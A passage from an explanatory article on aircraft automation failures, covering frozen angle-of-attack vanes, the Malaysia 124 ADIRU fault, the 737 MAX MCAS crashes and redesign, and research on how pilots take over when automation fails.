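| Activation threshold | Far above the frozen angles | Just below the angle in use |
| Effect | Protection fails to act when needed | Protection acts when not needed |

The trim made recovery harder. In normal law, the computers trim the stabiliser nose-up as the aircraft slows. The protection stops this when it activates, as it did on the Lufthansa flight, but here it never activated, so the stabiliser ran to its nose-up stop. When the stall warning sounded, the crew applied full thrust, which also raises the nose because the engines hang below the wings.

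The control law then changed to direct law, in which automatic trim does not work, so the pilots could bring the stabiliser back only by turning the trim wheel by hand. According to the investigation's findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they did not recognise that the stabiliser was at the stop and did not use the wheel. The nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and they had too little height to recover. The change of law did not start the accident, but it removed automatic trim when the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

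The crew had an independent check, because the test programme gave minimum speeds and the airspeed readings were correct. If the pilots had stopped slowing down at those speeds, the frozen vanes would not have mattered on this flight.

### An accelerometer that came back after four years

A system can also lose its redundancy long before it needs it. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur, pitched up sharply during its climb. The cause was false inertial data, not air data, from failed accelerometers in its ADIRU.

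The 777's ADIRU contains six accelerometers, more than it needs. One failed in 2001, and the software excluded it. The unit worked normally with the others, so it stayed in service. When another accelerometer failed four years later, during flight 124, the software excluded that one but readmitted the one that had failed in 2001, which was still sending false values. The primary flight computer and the autopilot then used those values. Qantas 72's computers also readmitted a suspect source, but after 1.2 seconds rather than four years.

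ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) reports that the crew saw a low-airspeed message, and that the speed display then showed the aircraft approaching both its overspeed limit and its stall speed. According to an FAA directive reproduced in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control, off Perth*, the aircraft climbed above 41,000 feet, slowed to 158 knots and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall.

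A summary on a pilots' forum, *Malaysia Airlines 777 Perth*, describes the recovery. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle commanded more power, and he pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The aircraft pitched up again and climbed another 2,000 feet. He tried both autopilots, but each banked the aircraft and lowered its nose, so he flew back to Perth by hand.

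The flaw had been in the ADIRU's software from the start, and testing had missed it. Johnson and Holloway use the case in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (2007) to illustrate how fault tolerance can hide failures. An airline has little reason to replace a unit that still works after its first fault, and the next fault may then trigger code that has never run in service. The FAA ordered operators to replace the software. The new version stopped the unit from readmitting a failed sensor, but a unit can still run out of spare sensors unless someone monitors how many remain.

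### Would dissimilar sensors have prevented these events?

Engineers often propose using dissimilar sensors, which measure the same quantity with different designs, to guard against common-cause failure. On Lufthansa 1829, a different model of vane in position 1 or 2 might well have kept moving. With vane 3 also working, the vote would then have rejected the frozen vane. But all three vanes on that aircraft had the same part number and only two froze, so identical sensors do not always fail together. Vanes of different designs could also still have frozen on the same day.

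The position of the odd sensor matters too. EASA still allows a UTC Aerospace vane in the standby position beside two Thales vanes. This gives the aircraft some diversity, but if the two Thales vanes stick at similar angles, they can outvote the third as before. The directive's remedy is to put the more weather-resistant model where the ELACs use it, rather than to make the sensors dissimilar.

A 2012 incident involving an A330 supports the case for diversity more strongly. All three of the aircraft's vanes iced up and the computers pushed the nose down, according to AVweb's *Airbus Pilots Warned Of Icing Problems*. The common cause was a cone-shaped mounting plate that Airbus had expected to resist ice better. Three vanes blocked in the same way may not disagree, which leaves the computers no discrepancy to detect. A flat plate under even one vane could have exposed the problem, though the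 two blocked vanes would still have outvoted a single working one.

It is doubtful that another sensor model would have helped XL Airways Flight 888T. Rinsing unprotected sensors can put water into more than one design, and it is not known whether another model would have kept it out.

Malaysia 124 is the best test of whether a separate source of inertial data helps, because the 777 already carried one, the standby air data and attitude reference unit. The primary flight computer compared the two sources, and the ATSB told Aviation Today (2006) that this reduced the severity of the first pitch-up. It did not prevent the upset, because a second source helps only as far as the software lets it override the first.

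Different sensors can also share other equipment, such as a power supply. Airbus' *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements V12* (2026) lists an optional modification that separates the electrical supplies of vanes 1 and 3. Without it, one power fault could affect both vanes, even if they came from different manufacturers.

Comparing different physical quantities is more promising than comparing different makes of vane. Angle of attack can be estimated from airspeed, weight and load factor, and the airspeed was correct on both Airbus flights with two frozen vanes. Some newer aircraft calculate backup values this way. But the check depends on its other inputs, and pitot probes can also agree on a wrong speed. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) reports A320neo simulations in which wrong speeds in the same range from two or three probes could make the flight path unstable just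 after take-off. No crew had met this in service. Until airlines installed new ELAC software, EASA required pilots to check their airspeed more carefully during the take-off run and to stop if it was unreliable.

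## How did one sensor push down the nose of the 737 MAX, and what happens now when two disagree?

The Airbus computers in the earlier sections received angles from three vanes. The Boeing 737 MAX has two, one on each side of the nose, and its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) originally used only one of them on any given flight. When that vane read far too high, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft.

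### Why the aircraft had MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. The FAA explains that these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft is close to a stall or in a tight turn. Boeing added software called MCAS to supply the missing force. At a high angle of attack, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser towards nose-down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep the nose up.

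MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The original version followed these steps:

1. The angle of attack from the vane in use rises above a threshold that depends on Mach number.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and much less at high ones.
3. When the angle falls well below the threshold, MCAS moves the stabiliser back and resets.
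4. If a pilot uses the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stops. Five seconds after the pilot releases them, a new activation begins if the angle is still high.

Boeing assumed that pilots would always trim until the force on the column was gone, in which case the last step would do little harm. But each new activation started from the stabiliser's current position, and Boeing had limited the size of each activation without limiting their total.

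Only one of the 737 MAX's two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight, according to the final report on Lion Air 610, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation authority, KNKT. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated, each using the angle-of-attack vane on its own side. A bad left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not the next.

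Second, pulling the column back on a 737 normally cuts off any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing suspended this cutoff while MCAS was active. Pilots therefore could not stop the stabiliser by pulling back, as they could on older 737s.

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in 2012, the limit on its stabiliser movement was 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Boeing kept the hazard classified as "major", partly because it considered an unwanted movement most serious at high Mach numbers, where the limit had hardly changed. In the simulator tests used to support that classification, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots did not face the false stall warning and conflicting instruments that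 such a reading causes. The classification also made it easier to justify relying on a single vane, because the FAA's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions.

### How repeated activations overpowered the elevator

The cockpit trim scale has one unit per degree of stabiliser movement, and zero is fully nose-down. Lion Air 610 flew with the stabiliser at roughly 5.5 units when the captain had it under control. A full activation of 2.5 degrees takes 9.3 seconds. With the flaps up, the pilots' trim switches move the stabiliser more slowly. On that flight, eight seconds of nose-up trim moved it 1.6 units, a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot would have to hold the switch for 12.5 seconds to undo one full activation.

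Suppose instead that the pilot presses it for only two seconds each time, at a speed low enough for MCAS to use its full 2.5 degrees.

| Event | Change in units | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5.5 |
| First activation | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| Pilot trims for two seconds | +0.4 | 3.4 |
| Second activation | −2.5 | 0.9 |
| Pilot trims for two seconds | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| Third activation | −1.3 | 0, fully nose-down |

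Even with the five-second pauses, this takes less than 40 seconds.

The pilot can still pull on the column to move the elevators, but the force needed grows as the stabiliser moves further nose-down. In the last minute of the Lion Air flight, the first officer was pulling with 65 pounds when the stabiliser was at 2.9 units, 82 pounds at 1.3 and 93 pounds at 0.3, an increase of about 11 pounds per unit. Certification tests may require no more than 75 pounds, with two hands and for a short time. On this trend, the force reached that limit at about 2 units. One full activation from 5.5 units stops before that point, but a second goes well past it.

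The estimate is rough because the force also depends on airspeed. It is probably too low, since the aircraft was still descending while he pulled. When investigators tried two full activations in a simulator with no nose-up trim in between, one participant called the column "too heavy".

### Lion Air 610: a detected fault replaced by an undetected one

The aircraft had flown for several days with a faulty left angle-of-attack sensor. A winding inside it lost contact below about 60 °C. The ADIRU could detect this fault, and warning flags repeatedly replaced the captain's speed and altitude readings. On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar fitted another sensor. It read about 21 degrees too high, but the ADIRU marked its angles as valid because the sensor was electrically sound.

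The replacement had come from Xtra Aerospace, a Florida workshop that had fitted a new vane and recalibrated the sensor in 2017. The workshop's measuring instrument had a switch for "relative" mode, in which it subtracts a fixed offset from every reading. Investigators showed that calibrating a sensor in this mode could introduce the same error into both of its electrical outputs. They created a 25-degree error this way, and the sensor passed every test in the repair manual. One output feeds the ADIRU and the other the stall warning, so both would have received the false angle. Investigators identified no trace of the sensor in the wreckage, so miscalibration remains the likely but unproven cause.

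The test after installation should have revealed the sensor's error. In a trial with a sensor that was about 33 degrees off, the readout showed −31.9 degrees, far outside the manual's limit of 5 degrees either side of zero. The Denpasar engineer recorded no readings, and the photographs offered as evidence of the test were of a different aircraft.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta and had the same problem. They turned off the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches and carried on. They logged disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light about the column's artificial feel. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned the pressure sensing system and an electrical connector, and cleared the aircraft to fly.

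Those symptoms suggested a fault somewhere other than the vane. The ADIRU uses the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so one false angle corrupted both. Soon after Lion Air 610 took off at 6:20 the next morning, the captain's display showed an airspeed 9 knots lower and an altitude 230 feet lower than the first officer's. The captain's stick shaker had started as the nose lifted off the runway, and it continued for most of the flight. He asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, and later for the checklist.

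MCAS first activated when the flaps came up at 6:22:33. In about ten seconds the stabiliser moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS, though nothing suggests that he knew this. MCAS resumed when the flaps were fully up again at 6:25:27.

KNKT lists 21 activations over the next five minutes. The captain countered each one, usually bringing the stabiliser back to between 4.5 and 6.3 units, while the first officer searched for the airspeed checklist and read it aloud. At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The published extracts from the voice recorder contain no mention of the trim at the handover.

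| Time | MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Lowest recorded position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

These four activations lasted 23 seconds in total and produced about 6.2 degrees of nose-down movement. The first officer used the switches for 10 seconds but would have needed 31 to cancel that movement. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute by 6:31:46, and the flight recorder stopped eight seconds later.

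A pilot who kept trimming could control the aircraft, as the captain did for five minutes, but it took much of his attention. Once someone else used the same switches for shorter periods, the aircraft quickly went out of control.

### Ethiopian 302: the same function, a different fault

By March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines had been warned about unwanted stabiliser movement. After the Lion Air crash, regulators required that crews be given instructions for stopping it, but not formal training, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports.

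The left vane failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Ethiopia's 2019 preliminary report gives its reading as 74.5 degrees, while the right vane read about 15. The error was nearly three times as large as Lion Air's. The first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the full 2.5 degrees. A pilot briefly trimmed it back to 2.4, but the second activation moved it to 0.4. The crew then trimmed it back to 2.3 and used the cutout switches.

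This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser well below its starting point, and the crew could not turn the manual trim wheel. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that later made the redesign compulsory, attributes the high forces on the wheel to the mistrimmed stabiliser and excessive airspeed together. According to the preliminary report, the electric trim was working again shortly before the crash. The pilots made two short nose-up inputs, and MCAS activated once more.

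Investigators still disagree about why the vane failed. The Ethiopian investigators concluded in their final report that electrical anomalies present since the aircraft was built had made the sensor's heater fail, and that the sensor then gave false values, according to AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) believes that an object, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off. It says it gave the Ethiopian investigators evidence of this, which they left out of the report. The final report also omitted the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself.

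A bird strike explains the data better than a heater failure does. When the vane breaks off, a counterweight inside the sensor drops, which the FAA says produces a high reading. The reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, which is hard to explain by a heater failure alone. The vane is heated, so losing it would probably also have registered as a heater fault. Whatever the cause, the false angle reached MCAS marked as valid.

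The second dispute is over the crew's role. Ethiopia's transport minister said the final report showed that a faulty safety feature caused the crash, according to the Ethiopian News Agency (ENA, 2022). The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. French investigators thought the pilots' actions had contributed, especially before MCAS first activated, according to Flightradar24's *ethiopian 302 final report*. Both criticisms may be right, but the design would still be at fault, because a single broken vane had created a situation in which the pilots had to act promptly and correctly for the people on board to survive.

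### The alert that most airlines did not have

The MAX was supposed to show an amber message, AOA DISAGREE, on both pilots' displays when the two angle-of-attack vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The message had been standard on new 737 NGs since 2006. On the MAX, the display software mistakenly tied it to an optional angle-of-attack dial that only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not chosen the dial, so the message could not appear on flight 610, although the vanes differed by 21 degrees throughout the flight.

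Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board reached the same conclusion, though the company brought the correction forward. Boeing reasoned that pilots fly by airspeed, attitude, altitude and thrust, and that the alert only supplements these.

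The alert would have shown the Lion Air crew that their various warnings could have a common source, because a false angle on one side explains both the stick shaker on that side and the disagreeing speeds and altitudes. It would not have identified the faulty vane or referred to MCAS, and its checklist contained no actions, so it might have changed little on the accident flight.

The AOA DISAGREE alert could have been more useful the night before. If the previous crew had seen and logged it, the engineers in Jakarta would have had a direct reason to examine the sensor their colleague had fitted that day.

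### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS, because without it or something comparable the aircraft does not meet the rules on column force. The new version has five main changes, which the FAA describes in detail:

1. **Comparison.** Each flight control computer now receives both angles. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight. They also disable Speed Trim, a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as the airspeed changes.
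2. **Middle-value selection.** While the vanes agree, MCAS uses the middle of three numbers: the left angle, the right angle and the selector's own previous output.
3. **One activation.** MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. The angle must then fall well below the threshold before another activation is possible. The trim switches pause MCAS but no longer reset it.
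4. **A fresh rise.** The angle must go from below the threshold to above it after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying manually.
5. **A limit on the total.** The computers compare the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a limit, they disable MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that the pilot can hold the aircraft level with the column alone.

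The reference position for the last rule resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold. The FAA does not expect the limit to take effect, because the other four changes should prevent repeated activations. The limit guards against faults that those changes do not cover.

Boeing also addressed faults in the computers themselves. Each computer now compares both computers' trim commands with its own calculation. If they differ for a total of one second, it can block the other computer's command.

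### When the vanes agree

Suppose a pilot flies a steep turn and the left vane reads 0.6 degrees higher than the right. The threshold in this example is 10 degrees.

| Moment | Left | Right | Previous output | New output | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 3.0° | 2.4° | 2.6° | 2.6° | Inactive |
| Turn begins | 8.0° | 7.4° | 2.6° | 7.4° | Inactive |
| Turn tightens | 10.5° | 9.9° | 7.4° | 9.9° | Inactive |
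| Turn tightens further | 12.0° | 11.4° | 9.9° | 11.4° | Trims nose-down, at most 2.5° |
| Pilot levels out | 6.0° | 5.4° | 11.4° | 6.0° | Returns the stabiliser and resets |

When the angle is rising, the previous output is below both readings, so the middle value is the lower of the two. MCAS therefore activates only after both readings have passed the threshold. When the angle is falling, the selector gives the higher reading.

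Boeing added the selector mainly for vanes that oscillate. If one vane reads a steady 3 degrees while the other swings between −2 and 8, they never differ by more than 5 degrees, so the comparison does not detect a fault. The selector's output stays at 3 degrees because the swinging value is always either the highest or the lowest of the three values.

### When the vanes disagree

In an error like Lion Air's, the left vane might read 25 degrees when the true angle of attack and the right vane's reading are both 4. The original MCAS, running in the left computer, would have activated as soon as the flaps came up and again after each use of the trim switches.

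In the new version, the computers start comparing the two vanes once the flaps are up, and the readings differ by 21 degrees. After the set time, which the FAA does not specify, the computers disable MCAS and Speed Trim. MCAS is unlikely to activate before then, because the fourth rule requires a new rise in the reading and the left vane was already reading high before the flaps came up.

The crew sees a master caution, a flight control light and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light, none of which requires immediate action. The AOA DISAGREE message also appears because the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees. A difference of 7 degrees would disable MCAS without producing that message. For the rest of the flight, the column will feel too light if the aircraft gets close to a stall. The airline must repair the fault before the next flight.

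After the redesign, the false angle no longer moves the stabiliser, but it still sets off the captain's stick shaker and corrupts the speed and altitude on that side. The crew would face many of the same warnings as on Lion Air 610.

### Why 5.5 degrees, and why one vane is sometimes enough

The 5.5-degree limit allows for sensor tolerance and brief differences in airflow, but the FAA does not say how much it allows for each. The sensor errors in the two accidents were far larger, at 21 and about 59 degrees, so a looser limit would have caught them too. Boeing could set a fairly tight limit because a false alarm only disables a function that the aircraft rarely needs, whereas an A330 that rejects its airspeeds loses its stall protection.

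The same point addresses a concern about frozen vanes. If one vane sticks at 3 degrees in cruise, the comparison detects a disagreement only when the healthy vane reads above 8.5 degrees. MCAS could then shut down during the manoeuvre it was designed for, which is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without it.

If the ADIRU detects a fault in one sensor, such as a broken wire, the computers ignore that sensor and run MCAS on the other one, without comparing readings or selecting a middle value. Boeing's statement that MCAS "will now only turn on if both AoA sensors agree" is not true in this case.

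MCAS shuts down when its two sensors disagree because the computers can't identify which one is wrong. When they detect a fault in one sensor, they can ignore it and keep MCAS running on the other. This keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available and preserves normal handling, but the second vane could also fail during the same flight without the ADIRU detecting it. The FAA considers this extremely improbable. If it did happen, MCAS would activate once, by up to 2.5 degrees, and FAA pilots found that they could control the result with the column or the trim switches.

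Angle-of-attack vanes have failed together before, as on Lufthansa 1829. Limiting MCAS to one activation is therefore a stronger defence than comparing the two vanes, because it works however likely a joint failure is.

### What critics wanted changed

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposal. The British Airline Pilots Association (BALPA) and the families of those who died on Ethiopian 302, among others, wanted at least three sources of angle of attack. With three, the computers could exclude one that disagreed with the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA replied that the extra redundancy was unnecessary because the aircraft can fly and land safely with MCAS off.

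Some critics saw a contradiction in the aircraft needing MCAS for certification but being able to fly without it. The FAA compared MCAS to an engine. A twin-engine airliner must meet every rule with both engines running, but after one fails it only has to be able to continue and land safely. The comparison is valid as long as the aircraft is controllable near a stall without MCAS, and the FAA tested its stall behaviour with and without the system. But the comparison does not address the families' broader concern. A third source could also have helped to identify the false angle, which the crew must still do themselves.

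Others worried about errors too small for the comparison to detect. If one vane reads 5 degrees too high, the selector uses the other vane's lower, correct reading as the angle rises. If it reads 5 degrees too low, MCAS activates at an angle 5 degrees too high. The FAA tested fixed errors of up to 5.5 degrees and oscillating signals, and found the design safe with both.

Pilots' groups were more concerned with the cockpit. Several commenters wanted a signal whenever MCAS activates. The FAA refused because the trim wheels beside the pilots already turn visibly and audibly, and another signal could distract a pilot recovering from a high angle of attack. This reasoning is reasonable for a genuine activation but less convincing for a false one, because Speed Trim routinely turns the same wheels and a pilot may not notice the difference at once.

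BALPA and other pilots' associations also asked for a way to silence a false stick shaker, for example by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that the shaker is distracting but said it does not affect control of the aircraft. The agency also said some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their seats. US law later required Boeing to provide a way to silence the shaker and an additional source of angle-of-attack data.

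A more specific complaint was that either cutout switch on the MAX disconnects both the computers' trim commands and the pilots' own. Older 737s have a separate switch for each, which would have let the Ethiopian crew stop MCAS and still use electric trim to bring the stabiliser back. The FAA replied that the new MCAS shuts itself down after a detected failure, so pilots keep their electric trim and should not need the cutout switches.

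If pilots use the stabiliser cutout switches, they must turn the trim wheel by hand, which one commenter said takes about 15 turns per degree. The FAA measured how much force a range of men and women could apply and flew tests with the stabiliser farther out of trim than any failure of the new MCAS could leave it. It found the forces needed to turn the wheel acceptable up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. That result depends on the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total, since the crew of Ethiopian 302 had to turn the same wheel after an MCAS with no such limit had moved the stabiliser.

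## How well do pilots take over when the automation gives up?

The A330's switch to alternate law and the original MCAS were both safe only if the pilots recognised the fault and responded in time. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of NTSB recommendations published between the second 737 MAX crash and the redesign, explains that American guidance lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will do this, provided it shows that its controls and warnings minimise crew errors.

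The certification limits imply how reliably crews would have to take over. A "major" failure may happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. If a crew's mistake can turn it into a crash, and such crashes must stay below one in a billion hours, crews can make at most one mistake in 10,000 of these failures. If the failure happens only once in 10 million hours, the limit is one mistake in 100. Showing with 95% confidence that crews meet the stricter limit would take about 30,000 test handovers without a mistake. The evidence so far is a few dozen incidents and some simulator experiments with about 20 pilots each.

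### What a handover demands

In its work on Air France 447, the BEA listed what must be true before a designer can count on the crew:

1. The signs of the problem stand out enough to draw the pilots away from what they were doing.
2. The pilots find those signs credible.
3. The cockpit quickly shows what has failed, or training makes up for what it does not show.
4. The pilots have practised the memorised steps until noticing the fault is enough to trigger them.
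5. Nothing else in the cockpit suggests a different action.

An airspeed failure on the A330 met the first condition, because the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, but it met the others poorly. No message identified the airspeed disagreement, and the flight director bars could come back with guidance to climb. The memorised steps were meant to be done by reflex, but they applied only if the fault affected the safety of the flight, so the pilots had to judge that first.

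### Thirteen crews that lost their airspeeds

The BEA examined thirteen earlier cases from five airlines. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time, and every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights in which it can fly safely. Altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet that followed stall warnings.

But neither the recordings nor the crews' accounts showed anyone applying the unreliable airspeed procedure, or even its memorised steps. The flight director bars reappeared, so nobody had turned them off. Pilots were slow to adjust the locked thrust, and nobody tried to set the recommended pitch. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack readings disagreed.

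Statements from crews in 17 similar events, two of which were among the thirteen, help explain why. Some pilots found it hard to choose a procedure because so many warnings were active. Others were sure the speeds were wrong, and took the procedure's title to mean it was for cases of doubt. Many noticed the stall warning but considered it inconsistent with the situation.

These crews mostly held the cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin, and the probes cleared within minutes. That was enough because an A330 in alternate law roughly keeps its pitch and altitude for a while if the pilots don't move the stick. The good outcomes are therefore weak evidence that crews can diagnose the fault or cope with a longer one.

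The sample also can't show how often such an event ends in a crash, because the BEA included only cases with a crew report, which excludes crashes that killed the crew. Even without this selection bias, no losses in 13 events would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about one in five.

The finding that none of the thirteen crews followed the procedure is more reliable. Leaving out crashes can't explain it, because crews who survived should, if anything, have been more likely to follow the procedure than crews who crashed. But the sample could underrepresent crews who followed the procedure if those who did so smoothly were less likely to report the event.

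One case that the BEA left out because it had no crew report came much closer to an accident. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them with the stick all the way back. The angle of attack reached 10 degrees, and the load factor swung between −0.26 and 1.96 g over four minutes. Unlike the pilot of Air France 447, this crew pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

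Before the accident, Airbus had looked at 16 similar events, which ten airlines reported between February 2005 and March 2009. The stall warning had sounded in six of them. Each time, Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and it kept the failure in the "major" class. That classification depended on crews being trained in the procedure, so it would have been more useful to check whether any crew had used it.

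### Surprise in the simulator

Experiments can include crews who would have crashed in a real flight. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from their regular training. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the events were presented as they are in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly.

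That study did not report a check on whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) included one in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once announced and once without warning, in varying order. Each time, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. Before the unannounced stall, the pilots believed that they had moved on to an experiment about disorientation, and the researchers had just asked them to look away and rate their motion sickness.

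| Recovery step | Pilots who managed it, stall expected | Pilots who managed it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose promptly and far enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The 14 surprised pilots who failed the step in the second row did not necessarily all pull up, because rolling hard while lowering the nose also counted as a failure. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds with surprise, though some of the delay must come from looking away. All 20 pilots recovered, and on average they lost less than 200 feet more altitude when surprised.

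Every pilot had practised recoveries from eight upsets shortly beforehand, so the results of Landman and colleagues show that surprise disrupts even a freshly practised procedure. They provide little evidence about how well a pilot would do months after the last practice.

*Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that more closely matches Air France 447. Eight test pilots and eight airline pilots, all of whom had been A320 captains, flew three failures in an A320 simulator.

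| Event | Measured response | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear, with its own warning | Full thrust | 4.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Stabiliser fault, with its own message | Pressing the trim control | 5.5 s | 4.9 s |
| All pitot probes blocked, pilot has to recognise it | Levelling off | 23.4 s | 42.6 s |

Levelling an aircraft takes longer than pressing a button, so the rows are not directly comparable. But both groups had to level the same aircraft, so the 19-second gap between them probably reflects the time spent recognising the problem and deciding what to do more than the time spent handling the aircraft. The groups did not differ significantly when a warning identified the problem. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, about as long as these airline pilots needed just to level off. These pilots also knew they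 were in an experiment about abnormal events.

More recent work separates surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios each. One scenario had a false stall warning after a bird strike and another had a blank main display, but none involved unreliable airspeed. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken digits and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

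Pilots who reported more startle answered more slowly, but reported surprise made no measurable difference. This suggests that loud alarms may get a pilot's attention but slow the thinking that has to follow. The evidence is a correlation with the pilots' own ratings, so it does not establish that startle caused the delay.

All these results come from simulators. David Woods, who has long studied how people work with complex machines, warns in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* that pilots can respond very differently in real events.

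### "Immediate" action on the 737 MAX

In its hazard assessment of MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, take "immediate" action to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorised procedure. The word "immediate" came from the FAA's flight test guidance, and the NTSB reports no figure in seconds for it. Boeing applied the same assumptions to the flight controls of all its models.

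Boeing defended leaving the other alarms out of its simulator tests by saying that the tests concerned how pilots respond to stabiliser movement, whatever its cause. But the cause determines what else the pilots have to deal with at the same time.

On Ethiopian 302, the captain first trimmed against MCAS about 12 seconds after a nine-second activation began, and only partly cancelled it. Even the crew that landed safely the night before Lion Air 610 took several activations to notice that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. Their captain cut off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it off again. The NTSB includes this flight among those on which the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Although this crew saved the aircraft, their flight does not show that other crews would do so promptly or reliably.

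The FAA first responded to Lion Air 610 by ordering a more detailed runaway stabiliser procedure in November 2018, but this still relied on the crew and did not prevent the second crash. Two years later the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. This requirement went beyond repairing MCAS. A review had found an extremely remote fault in the flight control computers that also needed timely action by the pilots, and Boeing added the cross-check between the two computers to remove that need.

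That requirement covers one system on one aircraft. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make manufacturers of all American airliners recheck their assumptions against every alert a failure can trigger, and to develop validated methods for testing those assumptions. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

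### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of handover is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

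People are poor at watching for rare events, and their attention declines within about half an hour. Taking over requires practised skills, which fade when the automation does the daily work. It also requires a current understanding of what the system is doing, which operators have when they are actively controlling it but must build up if they have only been monitoring it. Good automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The more reliable the system, the less practice the operator gets, so Bainbridge expected the most successful automation to need the most investment in training.

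In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and Recker (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls had mostly survived, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this holds generally, more hours of hand flying in good conditions would exercise the skills that least need practice.

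### Training or redesign

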